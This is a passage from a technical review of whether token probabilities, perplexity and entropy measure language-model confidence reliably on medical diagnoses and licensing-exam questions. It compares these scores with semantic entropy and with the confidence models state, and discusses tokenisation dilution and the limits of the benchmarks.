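A generative model produces the earlier tokens of a word without access to the later ones, so the ratios from the cardiology documents don't apply to generated answers. The "San Francisco" example shows how much difference the later tokens can make, although GPT-2 and RoBERTa were also trained differently. In *Dual-objective Language Models*, Samuel and Charpentier (2025) trained models that can both write from left to right and fill gaps, with the same parameters and tokenizer. Scoring medical terms both ways in such a model would be a cleaner comparison, but their tests measured how often the models picked the right answer or sentence from a list.

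Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?*, studied how a token's position in its word affects how much earlier text helps generative models predict it. They gave three models passages from six books and repeatedly doubled the preceding text, from about 2,000 tokens to about 64,000. The extra text improved the prediction of a word's first token more than that of its later tokens for every class of words except function words such as "of" and "the". The difference was usually largest for nouns and adjectives.

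This supports the view that the later tokens depend mainly on the beginning of the word and not on the wider text, which in a medical answer would include the patient's history. But the experiment measured only changes in log probability, and a later token's probability can be stable without being close to 1. Hu and colleagues also found that longer contexts raised the probabilities of the models' top choices even when those choices were wrong, which is a separate reason to distrust high scores on long patient records.

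*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, the study of strings near the vocabulary cutoff, best separates the effect of splitting a string from the effect of its rarity. Strings just inside and just outside the cutoff are about equally common, so any jump in probability at the cutoff should come from the splitting. In models with 850 million parameters, a string was roughly 2.7 times as probable when it was a single token as when the tokenizer split it in two. In some models with fewer than 100 million parameters, the factor was as high as 17.

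Splitting therefore lowers the probability of the whole string, while averaging over its tokens pushes the score back up. Which effect is stronger depends on how likely the term was to begin with. Suppose the factor of 2.7 held for a particular term that has probability p as a single token. Split in two, its whole-term probability would be p/2.7 and its length-normalised probability √(p/2.7), which is higher than p whenever p is below 0.37:

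| Probability as one token | Whole-term probability when split | Length-normalised probability when split |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.47 |

Splitting would raise the score of an unlikely term and lower that of a likely one, bringing the two scores closer together. The factor is an average over many strings and contexts, and it may be smaller for larger models. If it fell to 1.5, splitting would raise the score of every term with a probability below 0.67, even though it would make the model less likely to write the term.

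## Tests on open-ended diagnoses

A word can be easy to predict without being the right diagnosis, so the measurements on masked models don't establish how well token probabilities detect a model's medical errors. Several research teams have tested this on diagnoses that models wrote in their own words. Scores that average token probabilities mostly did better than guessing, but usually worse than scores that compare several answers to the same question. None of these studies varied the number of tokens in a diagnosis while holding everything else constant, so they don't show how much of the weakness comes from tokenisation.

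### A benchmark with growing patient information

Ren and colleagues wanted to know whether a model's confidence rises in step with its accuracy as it learns more about a patient. They took cases from three collections and asked for a diagnosis without offering any options:

- **DDXPlus:** 171 synthetic patients, whose records GPT-4.1 rewrote as conversations with a doctor
- **MediTOD:** 231 conversations between doctors and patients
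- **MedQA:** 181 case descriptions from medical licensing exams, with the answer options removed

This test used only cases with more than ten turns or sentences. The model received 1, 20, 40, 60, 80 and then 100 percent of each case, starting with a single exchange or sentence, and gave a new diagnosis at every level. Accuracy rose roughly linearly for both Llama 3.1 and GPT-4.1, so a good confidence score should have risen too.

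Of the 27 scores, 10 use the token probabilities of one answer, 13 compare several answers to the same question, and 4 ask the model how confident it is. All the token-level results come from Llama 3.1.

Eight of the ten token-level scores average over the tokens in some way, and one takes the highest token probability. The tenth measures how much of the probability of a token's alternatives belongs to those that keep the meaning. The benchmark omits the whole-term probability and the lowest token probability, the two simplest scores that easy tokens can't raise, so it can't show whether the token-level scores would have done better without averaging.

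These are the correlations between confidence and accuracy for three of the averaged scores:

| Score | DDXPlus | MediTOD | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token probability | 0.794 | 0.306 | 0.994 |
| Perplexity | 0.508 | 0.431 | 0.978 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.905 |

All three tracked accuracy closely on MedQA and much less reliably elsewhere. But most of the published p-values are consistent with correlations calculated from only six points, one for each level of information. With six points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant, and only the MedQA figures do. By the standard formula, the 95 percent confidence interval for perplexity's correlation of 0.508 on DDXPlus runs from about −0.5 to 0.9.

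None of the 228 correlations that Ren and colleagues report for the two models is negative, although many are close to 0. Some should have fallen below 0 by chance, so the figures may be absolute values. If so, a weak correlation could be positive or negative.

Like any correlation across groups, even a perfect one here wouldn't show which diagnoses are wrong. AUROC measures that more directly. The next table gives the best result from each group of scores for Llama 3.1:

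| Best score of its kind | DDXPlus | MediTOD | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of one answer | 0.593 | 0.560 | 0.766 |
| Comparison of several answers | 0.652 | 0.628 | 0.685 |
| Confidence the model states | 0.670 | 0.636 | 0.641 |

Token-probability scores ranked last on DDXPlus and MediTOD but first on MedQA, where mean token entropy did best. On DDXPlus and MediTOD, the best score was one that compares the probability of the diagnosis with and without the patient's information, or a variant of it.

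These figures overstate how well the token-level scores would work in practice, because they show the best of ten scores, picked using the same cases it was tested on. A hospital would have to choose one score in advance. If it had chosen mean token entropy because of the 0.766 on MedQA, it would have got 0.501 on DDXPlus, which is no better than guessing.

### Deciding when to stop asking questions

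Ren and colleagues also used the scores to control a consultation between a model playing the doctor and a simulated patient. The model kept asking questions until its confidence score passed a fixed threshold, then gave its diagnosis. MedConf, the researchers' own method, checks the patient's symptoms against medical literature.

| Score that ended the consultation | Average utterances | Correct diagnoses |
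|---|---|---|
| Mean token probability | 5.20 | 24% |
| Share of sampled answers that agree | 18.00 | 30% |
| Confidence the model states | 25.04 | 36% |
| MedConf | 17.84 | 36% |

The agent that relied on mean token probability stopped far too early, an error that averaging would produce. With a threshold under 0.80, for example, the agent would end the consultation on any five-token diagnosis whose last four tokens were certain, however doubtful the first was.

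But a model that is overconfident in its first guess would also stop early, even if every diagnosis were a single token. And if the score is just too high everywhere, raising the threshold would fix it. A fairer comparison would set each threshold so that all the agents asked roughly the same number of questions. This would show whether using mean token probability makes agents stop at worse moments or just too soon.

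The test may also have been small. The figures fit as few as 50 consultations, which would mean 12 correct diagnoses for mean token probability and 18 for MedConf.

In a further test on DDXPlus, the researchers added reworded repetitions of things the patient had already said, which should not change a good confidence score. Mean token probability stayed fairly steady. Its averages under three such conditions varied by 2.6 percent of their mean, compared with 11.7 percent for the model's stated confidence. This is an advantage, though a score that responds too little to new information would also look steady in this test.

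### Comparing several answers

In 2024, a team that included hospital physicians ran an earlier comparison on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3. They used 418 MedQA questions without the answer options, the 200 most recent case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and 105 scenarios of their own. The questions asked for either a diagnosis or a treatment. At least two physicians graded each answer independently, and they agreed 93 percent of the time.

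The team calculated the mean and the lowest token probability of each answer. They also had the model answer each question 15 times and measured how well the answers agreed, either by comparing their meanings numerically or by having GPT-4 count the answers that matched the most common one.

For diagnoses, the best agreement score had an AUROC of 0.77 with GPT-3.5, 0.79 with GPT-4, 0.77 with Llama 2 and 0.68 with Llama 3. The researchers treated 0.7 as the minimum for a useful score. Token probabilities reached it for diagnoses only with GPT-3.5, and only when it sampled tokens more randomly. Token probabilities did beat every other method for treatment questions with Llama 2, and they were well calibrated where they reached 0.7. The numerical comparison of meanings was not well calibrated, because nearly all its values fell between 0.8 and 1.

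The lowest token probability and the mean reached the threshold with the same model and had similar calibration. If dilution were the main problem, the lowest probability should have been clearly better. However, the prompts generally asked for step-by-step reasoning before the answer, which may have left little uncertainty in the final answer's tokens for either score to measure.

More recent models show a similar gap. Zhang and colleagues tested an agent that questioned a simulated patient, ordered examinations and then wrote a diagnosis. On 551 hospital cases covering seven diseases, the length-normalised probability of the diagnosis had an AUROC of 0.747 with the open-weight model GLM-4.5-Air. Agreement between five runs had an AUROC of 0.860, a statistically significant difference. Agreement was also the best confidence score for the diagnosis with three other models.

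The practical difference was larger than one would expect from the two AUROC values. When the researchers accepted only diagnoses with a length-normalised probability of at least 0.98, they kept 22.5 percent of the cases, and 97.6 percent of those were right. With an agreement threshold of 0.90, they kept 49.4 percent, and 98.9 percent of those were right. Each rule accepted about three wrong diagnoses, but the agreement rule spared clinicians more than twice as many reviews, though it took about five times as much computation.

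Jones (2025) reports a comparable gap for exam questions in obstetrics and gynaecology, which GPT-4o answered ten times each. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.62, compared with 0.76 for semantic entropy, which groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread over the groups. When specialists graded a subset of 105 questions, semantic entropy reached 0.97, even though the software had grouped the answers successfully in only 30 percent of cases. The subset may have differed from the rest, but such a large change suggests that poor grading can make a confidence score look worse than it is.

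If medical terms cause special trouble for token probabilities, a token-probability score should trail semantic entropy by more on medical questions than on general ones. One result in *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, 2026) fits this. The paper compares semantic entropy with a score labelled PE, which usually stands for predictive entropy. For one older model, PE was far behind semantic entropy on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions (0.678 against 0.842), but only slightly behind on four general sets. Long terms could explain the difference, but so could synonyms, which raise any entropy that ignores meaning.

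### How strong is the case against tokenisation?

Ren and colleagues argue that medicine's long and complex terms make token-level scores less reliable. Their main illustration is the anticholinergic case with its average of 0.754. They give a second worked example, in which a patient reports stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, and the model answers "appendicitis". The three tokens have these probabilities:

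| append | icit | is |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3204 | 0.9722 | 0.9999 |

The mean is 0.764, more than twice the whole-term probability of 0.31, so it overstates the model's confidence in this diagnosis. When the researchers drew 15 answers, ten were appendicitis, which gives an agreement score of 0.67, also well above 0.31. They drew the answers at a temperature of 0.5, which makes likely tokens even likelier, so an agreement score can overstate a model's confidence too.

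Both examples show that dilution happens in real medical answers, but not that it explains the poor results on DDXPlus and MediTOD, because the benchmark doesn't compare diagnoses with few tokens to diagnoses with many. If dilution were responsible, the scores should fail most where diagnosis names differ most in length, or where wrong diagnoses have more easy tokens than right ones.

On MedQA, mean token probability, perplexity and mean token entropy all followed accuracy closely, even though licensing exams are full of long disease names and Llama 3.1 used the same tokenizer for all three collections. This is hard to reconcile with a simple argument that dilution makes the scores useless. Dilution must have raised many of the MedQA scores too, but it may have affected right and wrong diagnoses about equally, or the model's uncertainty may have been large enough to affect the scores anyway.

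The simplest agreement score is a useful check because it counts matching answers instead of averaging over tokens. With Llama 3.1, its correlation with accuracy was 0.555 on DDXPlus, 0.285 on MediTOD and 0.865 on MedQA. With GPT-4.1, the correlations were 0.105, 0.356 and 0.834. The token-level scores followed much the same pattern. Something about DDXPlus and MediTOD evidently makes confidence hard to measure even without dilution.

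The result for the highest token probability also counts against the tokenisation argument. This score depends entirely on a diagnosis's easiest token, so dilution should affect it more than any other score. Yet its correlation on MediTOD was 0.807, far above the 0.306 for the mean. Six data points are too few to conclude that it is the better score.

The benchmark has one comparison with and without division by length, for entropy over sampled answers. The plain version had correlations of 0.578, 0.579 and 0.897 on DDXPlus, MediTOD and MedQA, and the length-normalised version had 0.473, 0.473 and 0.988. Normalising seems to have lowered the correlation slightly on DDXPlus and MediTOD and raised it on MedQA. But each version has almost the same correlation on DDXPlus as on MediTOD, which would be a strange coincidence for two unrelated collections. Two other scores also have exactly the same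 correlations on both, so the published table may contain copying errors.

### Missing information and other explanations

Ren and colleagues offer another explanation. Stomach pain and fever fit food poisoning, but they also fit appendicitis and a urinary tract infection. A doctor would want to know more before choosing. A model may instead give a high probability to the disease that most often follows such a description, without allowing for what the patient hasn't yet said. The probability of the whole term would then also be too high, and a better way of combining the token probabilities wouldn't correct it.

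Missing information might also explain why MedQA was easier. The first sentence of an exam case often gives the patient's age, sex and main complaint, while the first exchange of a DDXPlus conversation may contain only a yes-or-no answer about one symptom. Confidence is more likely to track accuracy when the early information is useful.

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of worse information by removing the medical history from the simulated patient's instructions. The patient then made up symptoms, but the agent could still order the same examinations. Accuracy fell from 90.6 to 70.2 percent. Agreement between runs dropped sharply, but the length-normalised probability of the diagnosis barely changed. For pneumonia, it rose and stayed above 0.90 even though accuracy fell.

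Dilution could account for part of this. If the probability of the first token in a five-token name drops from 0.95 to 0.75 and the other tokens are certain, the length-normalised probability falls only from 0.99 to 0.94. The rise for pneumonia is harder to explain, because averaging can make a fall look smaller but can't turn it into a rise unless the model also switches to names with more easily predicted tokens. The seven diseases were the same in both conditions, so the correct names hadn't become longer. A more natural reading is that the model treated the invented symptoms as real evidence because they were plausible.

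The length-normalised probability still ranked right diagnoses above wrong ones about as well as before. But a clinic that had chosen a probability threshold on well-documented cases would accept many more errors when the patient's account was unreliable.

*Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) tests more directly whether a score reacts to missing information. Its AUROC is the chance that an ambiguous medical question gets a higher uncertainty score than a clear one. For one model, mean token entropy had AUROCs of 0.59, 0.54 and 0.52 on three sets of questions. Semantic entropy was no better, ranging from 0.45 to 0.62 across the models. A detector built for the purpose was almost perfect, so the difference between ambiguous and clear questions was detectable. Because semantic entropy also failed, averaging over the tokens of a term can't be the only cause of the weakness.

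In an extreme case, a model's diagnoses may hardly depend on the patient. *Diagnosing Rare Genetic Diseases From Facial Images Using Visual Prompting* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had three recent open-weight models list 50 possible diseases for each of 4,746 photographs of patients. For every model, the correlation between the perplexity over all the disease names in a list and whether the list contained the right disease was below 0.1 in absolute value.

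Rare genetic diseases have some of the longest names in medicine, and averaging token probabilities over 50 of them would hide almost any single low probability. But the models' stated confidence, which involves no averaging over tokens, was just as uninformative. The models also named largely the same diseases when Song and colleagues showed them a different patient's face. On the rarer diseases, a fixed list of 50 names drawn at random was right more often than any of the models. Combining token probabilities differently can't recover information about the patient that the model didn't use.

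### How to separate the explanations

*Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* (Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues, 2026) is the only one of these studies that adjusts for the length of the diagnosis. GPT-4, Bard and Llama 2 had each listed ten possible diagnoses for 392 published cases. The study used another, small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to calculate the perplexity of each of the 11,698 diagnosis names given the text of its case. Physicians had judged 823 of the diagnoses correct.

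Correct diagnoses had a median perplexity of 43.3, compared with 133.3 for wrong ones, and perplexity distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.666. On lists that included a correct diagnosis, the diagnosis with the lowest perplexity was correct only about a quarter of the time. This is better than the one in ten expected from guessing, but far too unreliable for choosing a diagnosis.

Perplexity remained linked to correctness after the researchers adjusted for how long the diagnosis's name was, how common its words were and how many of them appeared in the case description. But such surface features alone reached an AUROC of 0.639, not far below the 0.671 for perplexity in the same analysis, and combining them with perplexity gave 0.694. Much of what perplexity detects may therefore be the wording of a diagnosis rather than how well it fits the patient.

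One of their examples also shows the problem with simply replacing averages with products. For a patient with "Immune checkpoint inhibitor-associated pneumonitis", a lung inflammation caused by cancer drugs, perplexity favoured the correct name, which scored 19.0, over the wrong answer "Infection", which scored 30.7 (lower is better). The correct name has at least four tokens, so its whole-term probability was at most about 1 in 130,000. If "Infection" is a single token, its probability was about 1 in 31, and the product would have scored this vaguer, wrong answer more than 4,000 times higher than the correct one.

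This example differs from ordinary confidence scoring because Qwen2.5-1.5B didn't write the diagnoses. A model usually gives its own answers much higher probabilities than these. But dividing by length can help as well as harm whenever scores are used to compare a short general name with a long specific one.

Hirosawa and colleagues propose two controls for future work. Researchers could match right and wrong diagnoses for length and word frequency, and they could score each diagnosis against another patient's case. If a name gets almost the same score with the wrong case, the score mostly reflects how familiar the name is.

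An experiment on tokenisation could add these controls to Ren and colleagues' design. It would need diagnoses that are about equally common but differ in token count, and a model that diagnoses each case once with the full history and once with part of it missing. The researchers would calculate the mean, the whole-term probability and the lowest token probability for every answer. All three use the same token probabilities, so this would require no extra runs of the model.

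If dilution is the main problem, the mean should separate right from wrong diagnoses less well when the names vary widely in length than when they are equally long, even if the model has the full history. This difference should be much smaller for the lowest token probability. If missing information is the main problem, all three scores should stay too high when the history is incomplete, for both short and long names.

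One-token diagnoses would provide the clearest check, because their scores involve no averaging across tokens. If the scores failed just as badly on one-token names as on five-token names of equally common diseases, averaging could not be the cause.

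## Multiple-choice medical questions, where the answer is one token

When a model answers an exam question with a single letter, the mean, product and minimum of its token probabilities are all the same number. The answer also has no later tokens that are easy to predict because they only finish spelling a word. If those easy tokens spoil the scores of written diagnoses, the probability of a letter should be a better guide to whether the answer is right. It is a fairly good guide on licensing exams, but one-token answers have failed badly on another medical task.

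### The letter's probability and the model's stated confidence

In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. Each model had to reply in a fixed template with a letter and then its confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers compared this stated confidence with the probability the model assigned to the letter. The last two columns of the table split each model's answers at the letter probability that best separated correct answers from incorrect ones.

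| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, letter probability | Right above the threshold | Right below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 73% | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 94% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 | 98% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 | 0.73 | 78% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 | 96% | 59% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 | 82% | 45% |
| Phi-3-Medium | 0.57 | 0.76 | 84% | 48% |
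| Gemma 2 9B | 0.60 | 0.74 | 78% | 43% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.56 | 0.76 | 85% | 47% |

The probability of the answer letter was a better guide to correctness than stated confidence in every model. Stated confidence was close to useless for most models, partly because they typically rated their answers above 80, whether right or wrong. Both scores tended to work better in more accurate models.

GPT-4o answered 89 percent of the questions correctly. A clinic could ask it 1,000 such questions and accept only the answers that met the thresholds Bentegeac and colleagues found best. If the clinic used the probability of the answer letter, it would accept about 717 answers, 14 of them wrong. If it used the model's stated confidence instead, it would accept about 616, with 29 wrong. Results would probably be somewhat worse in practice, because the researchers chose each threshold on the same questions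 they tested it on.

The thresholds were very high. GPT-4o's rounds to 100 percent, so a letter with a probability of 0.98 counted as doubtful. The models were also overconfident, which is reflected in their Brier scores. The Brier score measures the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Across the nine models, it ranged from 0.09 to 0.35 for letter probabilities and from 0.10 to 0.42 for stated confidence. Gemma 2 9B had the 0.35, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get if every answer were given a score of 0.5. Its letter probabilities still had an AUROC of 0.74, so they ranked its answers tolerably well even though they were far too high.

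Overconfidence of this kind is fairly easy to correct when the answer is one token. Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, tested two 7-billion-parameter models on exam questions in both languages. The average gap between option probability and accuracy ranged from 0.24 to 0.49, and temperature scaling with a single parameter removed 82 to 93 percent of it. Temperature scaling can't change which of four letters ranks first, although it can reverse the order of two diagnoses that have different numbers of tokens. Ranking questions by confidence was also useful, since Qwen2.5 got 43.9 percent of all the English questions wrong but only 9.8 percent of the fifth it was most confident about.

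The answer letter's probability also beat stated confidence on exam questions from India, mainland China, Taiwan and France. Its weakest results came from small models on the mainland Chinese exam, with AUROCs of 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B. Those answers were also single letters, so averaging across tokens can't explain the drop. Bentegeac and colleagues suspect the models had seen too little Chinese text in training.

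### Earlier and later comparisons

Gu, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Medical Predictions of Large Language Models*, had already made a similar comparison with six open-weight models. They used five datasets: two sets of general medical questions, the US licensing exam, the mainland Chinese licensing exam, and a private set of hospital notes with questions about details such as a patient's employment or tobacco use. They cut every question down to two options. The probability read from the model had a higher AUROC than the one it stated on all five sets, and most of the differences were statistically significant. The one exception they note is Llama 3.1 70B on the US exam. The gap was generally wider for smaller models. Sometimes a model chose an answer and then gave it a probability below 50 percent, which means it rated the other option higher.

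Gu and colleagues counted option A as the positive class, so their AUROCs, unlike those of Bentegeac and colleagues, measure how well the probability of A separates questions where A is right from questions where B is right. Suppose A is right half the time, and a model answers 90 percent of questions correctly whether A or B is right, always giving its choice a probability of 0.99. Its AUROC is 0.90, although its confidence contains no information about which answers are wrong. An AUROC for separating its right answers from its wrong ones would be 0.5. Comparing the two kinds of probability is still informative, because both refer to the same questions. But the high absolute values mostly reflect accuracy, and Gu and colleagues report that most models gave extreme probabilities even when they were wrong.

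Later models show the same gap outside medicine. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested four models, including Gemma 4 31B, on general multiple-choice questions without letting them reason first. The AUROC was 0.62 to 0.80 for the option's probability and 0.51 to 0.68 for confidence stated as a number. Stated confidence was better at predicting whether the model would later keep or withdraw its answer. *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* found no significant correlation between stated confidence and accuracy, even for ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5.

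### Scoring the words around the letter

Bentegeac and colleagues also calculated perplexity over the whole reply. This allows a small test of averaging, because the model, questions and answers stay the same and only the number of scored tokens changes. With Llama 3.1 70B, the AUROC fell from 0.84 for the answer letter alone to 0.77 for the full reply, and perplexity also did worse than the letter with the other models.

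The loss must come from tokens whose probabilities vary from one reply to the next. Dilution alone can't explain it, because every reply follows the same template and has nearly the same number of tokens, so predictable words alone would leave the AUROC at 0.84. The varying tokens are most likely those of the stated confidence. When a model splits its probability between 90 and 95, the reply's score falls, however probable the letter is. Disease names, unlike the template, also differ in length, so dilution and this variation can both affect the scores of written diagnoses.

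In a larger study, Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, scored longer replies. They gave ten open-weight models 1,810 clinical questions with four options each, and asked for a concise written answer that began with the letter. They scored the entire answer. For the two models trained to reason at length, they compared these scores:

| Score | DeepSeek-R1-70B | s1.1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the answer's tokens | 0.661 | 0.735 |
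| Sum of log probabilities, not divided by length | 0.686 | 0.773 |
| Semantic entropy over ten answers | 0.837 | 0.861 |

Leaving out the division by length helped a little. Semantic entropy did much better. The software grouped the ten answers by the option they chose, so differences in wording couldn't raise the entropy. Using the lowest token probability instead of the average made little difference, which is hard to explain if easy tokens are the only problem. The comparison lacks the probability of the letter alone, which would show how much of semantic entropy's lead comes from asking ten times and how much from ignoring the wording.

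### One-token answers that don't track disease

A one-token answer doesn't guarantee a useful probability. In *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) turned the hospital records of 660 patients into text, mostly a list of vital signs and laboratory values. They asked Mistral-7B and Llama 3 70B whether each patient had sepsis, an irregular heartbeat or heart failure, with "A" for yes and "B" for no. They used the probability of "A" as the patient's chance of having the disease.

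The probabilities barely differed between patients, all falling between 0.323 and 0.337. Even their order was uninformative, since the mean AUROC for distinguishing patients who had the disease from those who didn't was 0.499, which is no better than guessing.

The calibration figures from this study can mislead. For sepsis, both models had a calibration error of only 0.07 with the basic set of patient data, but 43 percent of the patients had sepsis, not far from the one-third probability that the models gave everybody. For heart failure, which only 11 percent had, the error rose to 0.21 and 0.25.

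Asking the models for a percentage was no better, with a mean AUROC of 0.509. A conventional classifier trained on the raw records did best. A classifier trained on the language models' internal representations of the same text came close to it for sepsis, so the relevant information had entered the network but didn't reach the probability of the letter. (That classifier had the advantage of learning from patients whose diagnoses were known.)

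Exam authors write each case to have one best answer, and models have trained on a lot of similar text. But estimating a patient's risk from about two dozen values requires knowing how common the disease is and how much each value should change the estimate. Gao and colleagues argue that language models often lack this knowledge. Without it, the probability of the next token has little to do with the probability of disease, even when the answer is a single token.

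Even on exam-style material, a model's selected answers can have high probabilities and still usually be wrong. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) tested models on specialist exam questions and case descriptions. The selected answers of one model, Laya, had an average probability of 0.716, but 9.6 percent were correct.

### Why exam results don't carry over to written diagnoses

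Token probabilities do seem to work better for letters than for written answers, but the advantage varies by model. With GPT-4, the letter's AUROC was 0.82, while token probabilities for written diagnoses stayed below 0.7 in the 2024 comparison by the team that included hospital physicians. With GPT-3.5, the letter reached only 0.70, and written diagnoses also reached 0.7 under one setting. The written answers came after step-by-step reasoning and included cases from outside the licensing exam, so the form of the answer was not the only difference.

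The mix of questions alone matters a good deal. Testoni and Calixto sorted theirs into eleven specialties and six types. In speech-language pathology, no model got more than 35 percent right, little better than guessing among four options, while in clinical psychology the best got 93 percent. Definitions were the easiest type for most models, and procedures were among the hardest. The quality of semantic entropy also varied, although the format and scoring method stayed the same. The medical model Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B was the most accurate on procedures but had the worst calibration and the worst separation of right from wrong answers on those questions. The small Llama 3.2 3B answered only about half of the obstetrics questions correctly but had the best AUROC there. An exam study and a diagnosis study could easily differ by this much even if tokenisation had no effect.

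The list of options changes what the probability means. Suppose a model, answering in its own words, would give appendicitis a probability of 0.30 as the cause of a patient's abdominal pain and divide the rest among many other diseases. An exam question lists appendicitis and three alternatives with a combined probability of 0.02. If the probabilities of the letters keep the same proportions, the letter for appendicitis gets 0.30/0.32, or about 0.94. That is reasonable in an exam, because the right answer is certain to be on the list. For a real patient, with no such list, 0.94 would be more than three times too high.

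Written answers also have problems that single-letter answers avoid, such as synonyms that split a diagnosis's probability and names of different lengths. A threshold from an exam study is therefore no use for written answers. Bentegeac and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to written responses, where the decision isn't confined to one token.

A cleaner test would give a model the same case and options twice, asking once for the letter and once for the full name of the disease, so that the difficulty and the alternatives are identical. If the letter's probability separated right from wrong answers better than the average token probability of the name, and the gap grew with the number of tokens in the names, that would be good evidence against averaging.

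### When the model reasons before choosing a letter

The good exam results come from models that answered immediately. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, asked seven models more than 15,000 questions in 57 subjects, once requesting only the answer letter and once requesting at least three steps of reasoning before it. Reasoning raised the average probability of the chosen letter in every model, and the increase was larger for wrong answers than for right ones.

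Better accuracy can't fully explain this. Fu and colleagues kept only the questions on which a model chose the same letter both times, which made its accuracy identical in the two conditions. Calibration error still rose in all seven models, from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o.

The final letter, like a written diagnosis, may only repeat a conclusion already reached in the reasoning. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of reasoning that ends by naming option C. The researchers had planned to test the calibration of the letter probabilities but found that this bias undermined the analysis.

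Reasoning before answering can raise the probability of the chosen answer even when the reasoning is unsound. One of Fu and colleagues' examples asks which of four signs is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. The model argued that bradycardia (a slow heartbeat) was a symptom, then correctly chose it as the exception, with a probability about 10 percentage points higher than when it had answered directly. But the probability can still carry some information about whether the answer is correct. In another example, a coherent but mistaken argument led to a wrong letter with a probability of 0.94, noticeably lower than the 0.99 or more that followed correct reasoning.

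When a model reasons at length before answering, it may be better to score more of the text than just the answer. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that, on mathematics questions, scores over the whole response had lower calibration error than scores over the answer tokens alone, although the confidence intervals sometimes overlapped. Small differences in probability between right and wrong solutions added up over many steps. The geometric mean often did better than the arithmetic mean, probably because an occasional improbable step lowers it more.

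## Evidence from chemistry and from names

Chemical names are often longer than disease names, and tokenizers also split many names of people, places and court cases. If easily predicted tokens hide a model's uncertainty about a diagnosis, they should hide it in these terms too. The most direct support comes from a study that compares the first token of each false phrase in generated text with the later tokens. The chemistry research describes a related problem but doesn't measure how much of it comes from splitting names into tokens.

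### Chemical terms in worked answers

General tokenizers break up systematic chemical names so badly that *ChEmbed* (2025) trained a separate tokenizer on more than two million such names to improve a model that searches chemical literature. Liu and colleagues built ChemAU to correct a general model's reasoning about chemistry problems. The general model answers in steps, and the system calculates an uncertainty score for each one. If a score exceeds a threshold, a small model trained on chemistry checks the facts in that step, and the general model continues from the corrected version. If a step contains a wrong term but its score stays below the threshold, the term goes unchecked and later steps build on it.

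They object to length-normalised probability because surrounding words such as "the" and "of" dilute it, not because the later tokens of a term do. They illustrate this with an everyday sentence and didn't test the average on chemistry questions.

Liu and colleagues also reject scores that weight each token by its contribution to the meaning. These methods set the weights by deleting part of a sentence and using a second model to measure how similar the result is to the original. Liu and colleagues argue that these second models have too little chemical knowledge. One of them, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, rated sentences as almost identical in two examples where the chemical terms meant completely different things. Two examples can't show how common such mistakes are, but the same weakness could affect methods that group sampled answers by meaning, which might put ferricyanide and ferrocyanide in one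 group.

ChemAU's own score for step i of a chain with L steps is:

uncertainty = max(−log p) + α(L − i)

The first part depends only on the least probable token in the step. The second part makes the test stricter for early steps, because the probability of a chemical term tends to rise each time the model repeats it. The published settings, −0.08 for α and −1.5 for the threshold, fit the description only if the score uses log probabilities without the minus sign. On that reading, the system checks the last step if its lowest token probability is below 0.22. The limit is 0.26 for the first step of three and 0.46 for the first step of ten.

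In the example about Yellow Prussiate of Potash, the wrong compound had a value of 0.72 at its first mention, well above 0.26. Liu and colleagues show ChemAU catching this error, so the step presumably contained a much less probable token. That token may have been inside the compound's name, if 0.72 is an average.

The ChemAU paper tested three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on chemistry questions from three difficult multiple-choice benchmarks, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA. On MMLU-Pro, Llama 3 8B answered 27.4 percent correctly alone and 53.6 percent with ChemAU, which pairs it with a chemistry model. The chemistry model alone got 11.3 percent, so the gain came from combining the two. When the general model had to redo its doubtful steps without the chemistry model, accuracy was up to 16.4 percentage points lower than with the full system.

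The adjustment for early steps improved accuracy by up to 9.7 points over using the lowest token probability alone. But at a given threshold, the adjustment can only add to the steps the system checks, so some of the gain may come from checking more steps. All these results measure the accuracy of corrected answers rather than AUROC, so they reflect the quality of the corrections as well as the quality of the score. They also don't compare chemical names with few tokens to those with many.

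### Invented details in biographies

Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, tested token-level scores on "entities", short units of text that are often names. Their dataset, HalluEntity, contains 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, which earlier researchers had divided into single facts and compared with Wikipedia. Yeh and colleagues used GPT-4o to trace the false facts back to the words responsible, then checked the results. In "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia", for example, the date is right but the place is wrong, so only "Ramos Mejia" counts as invented. The biographies contain 18,785 entities, averaging 1.63 words each, and 15 percent are invented.

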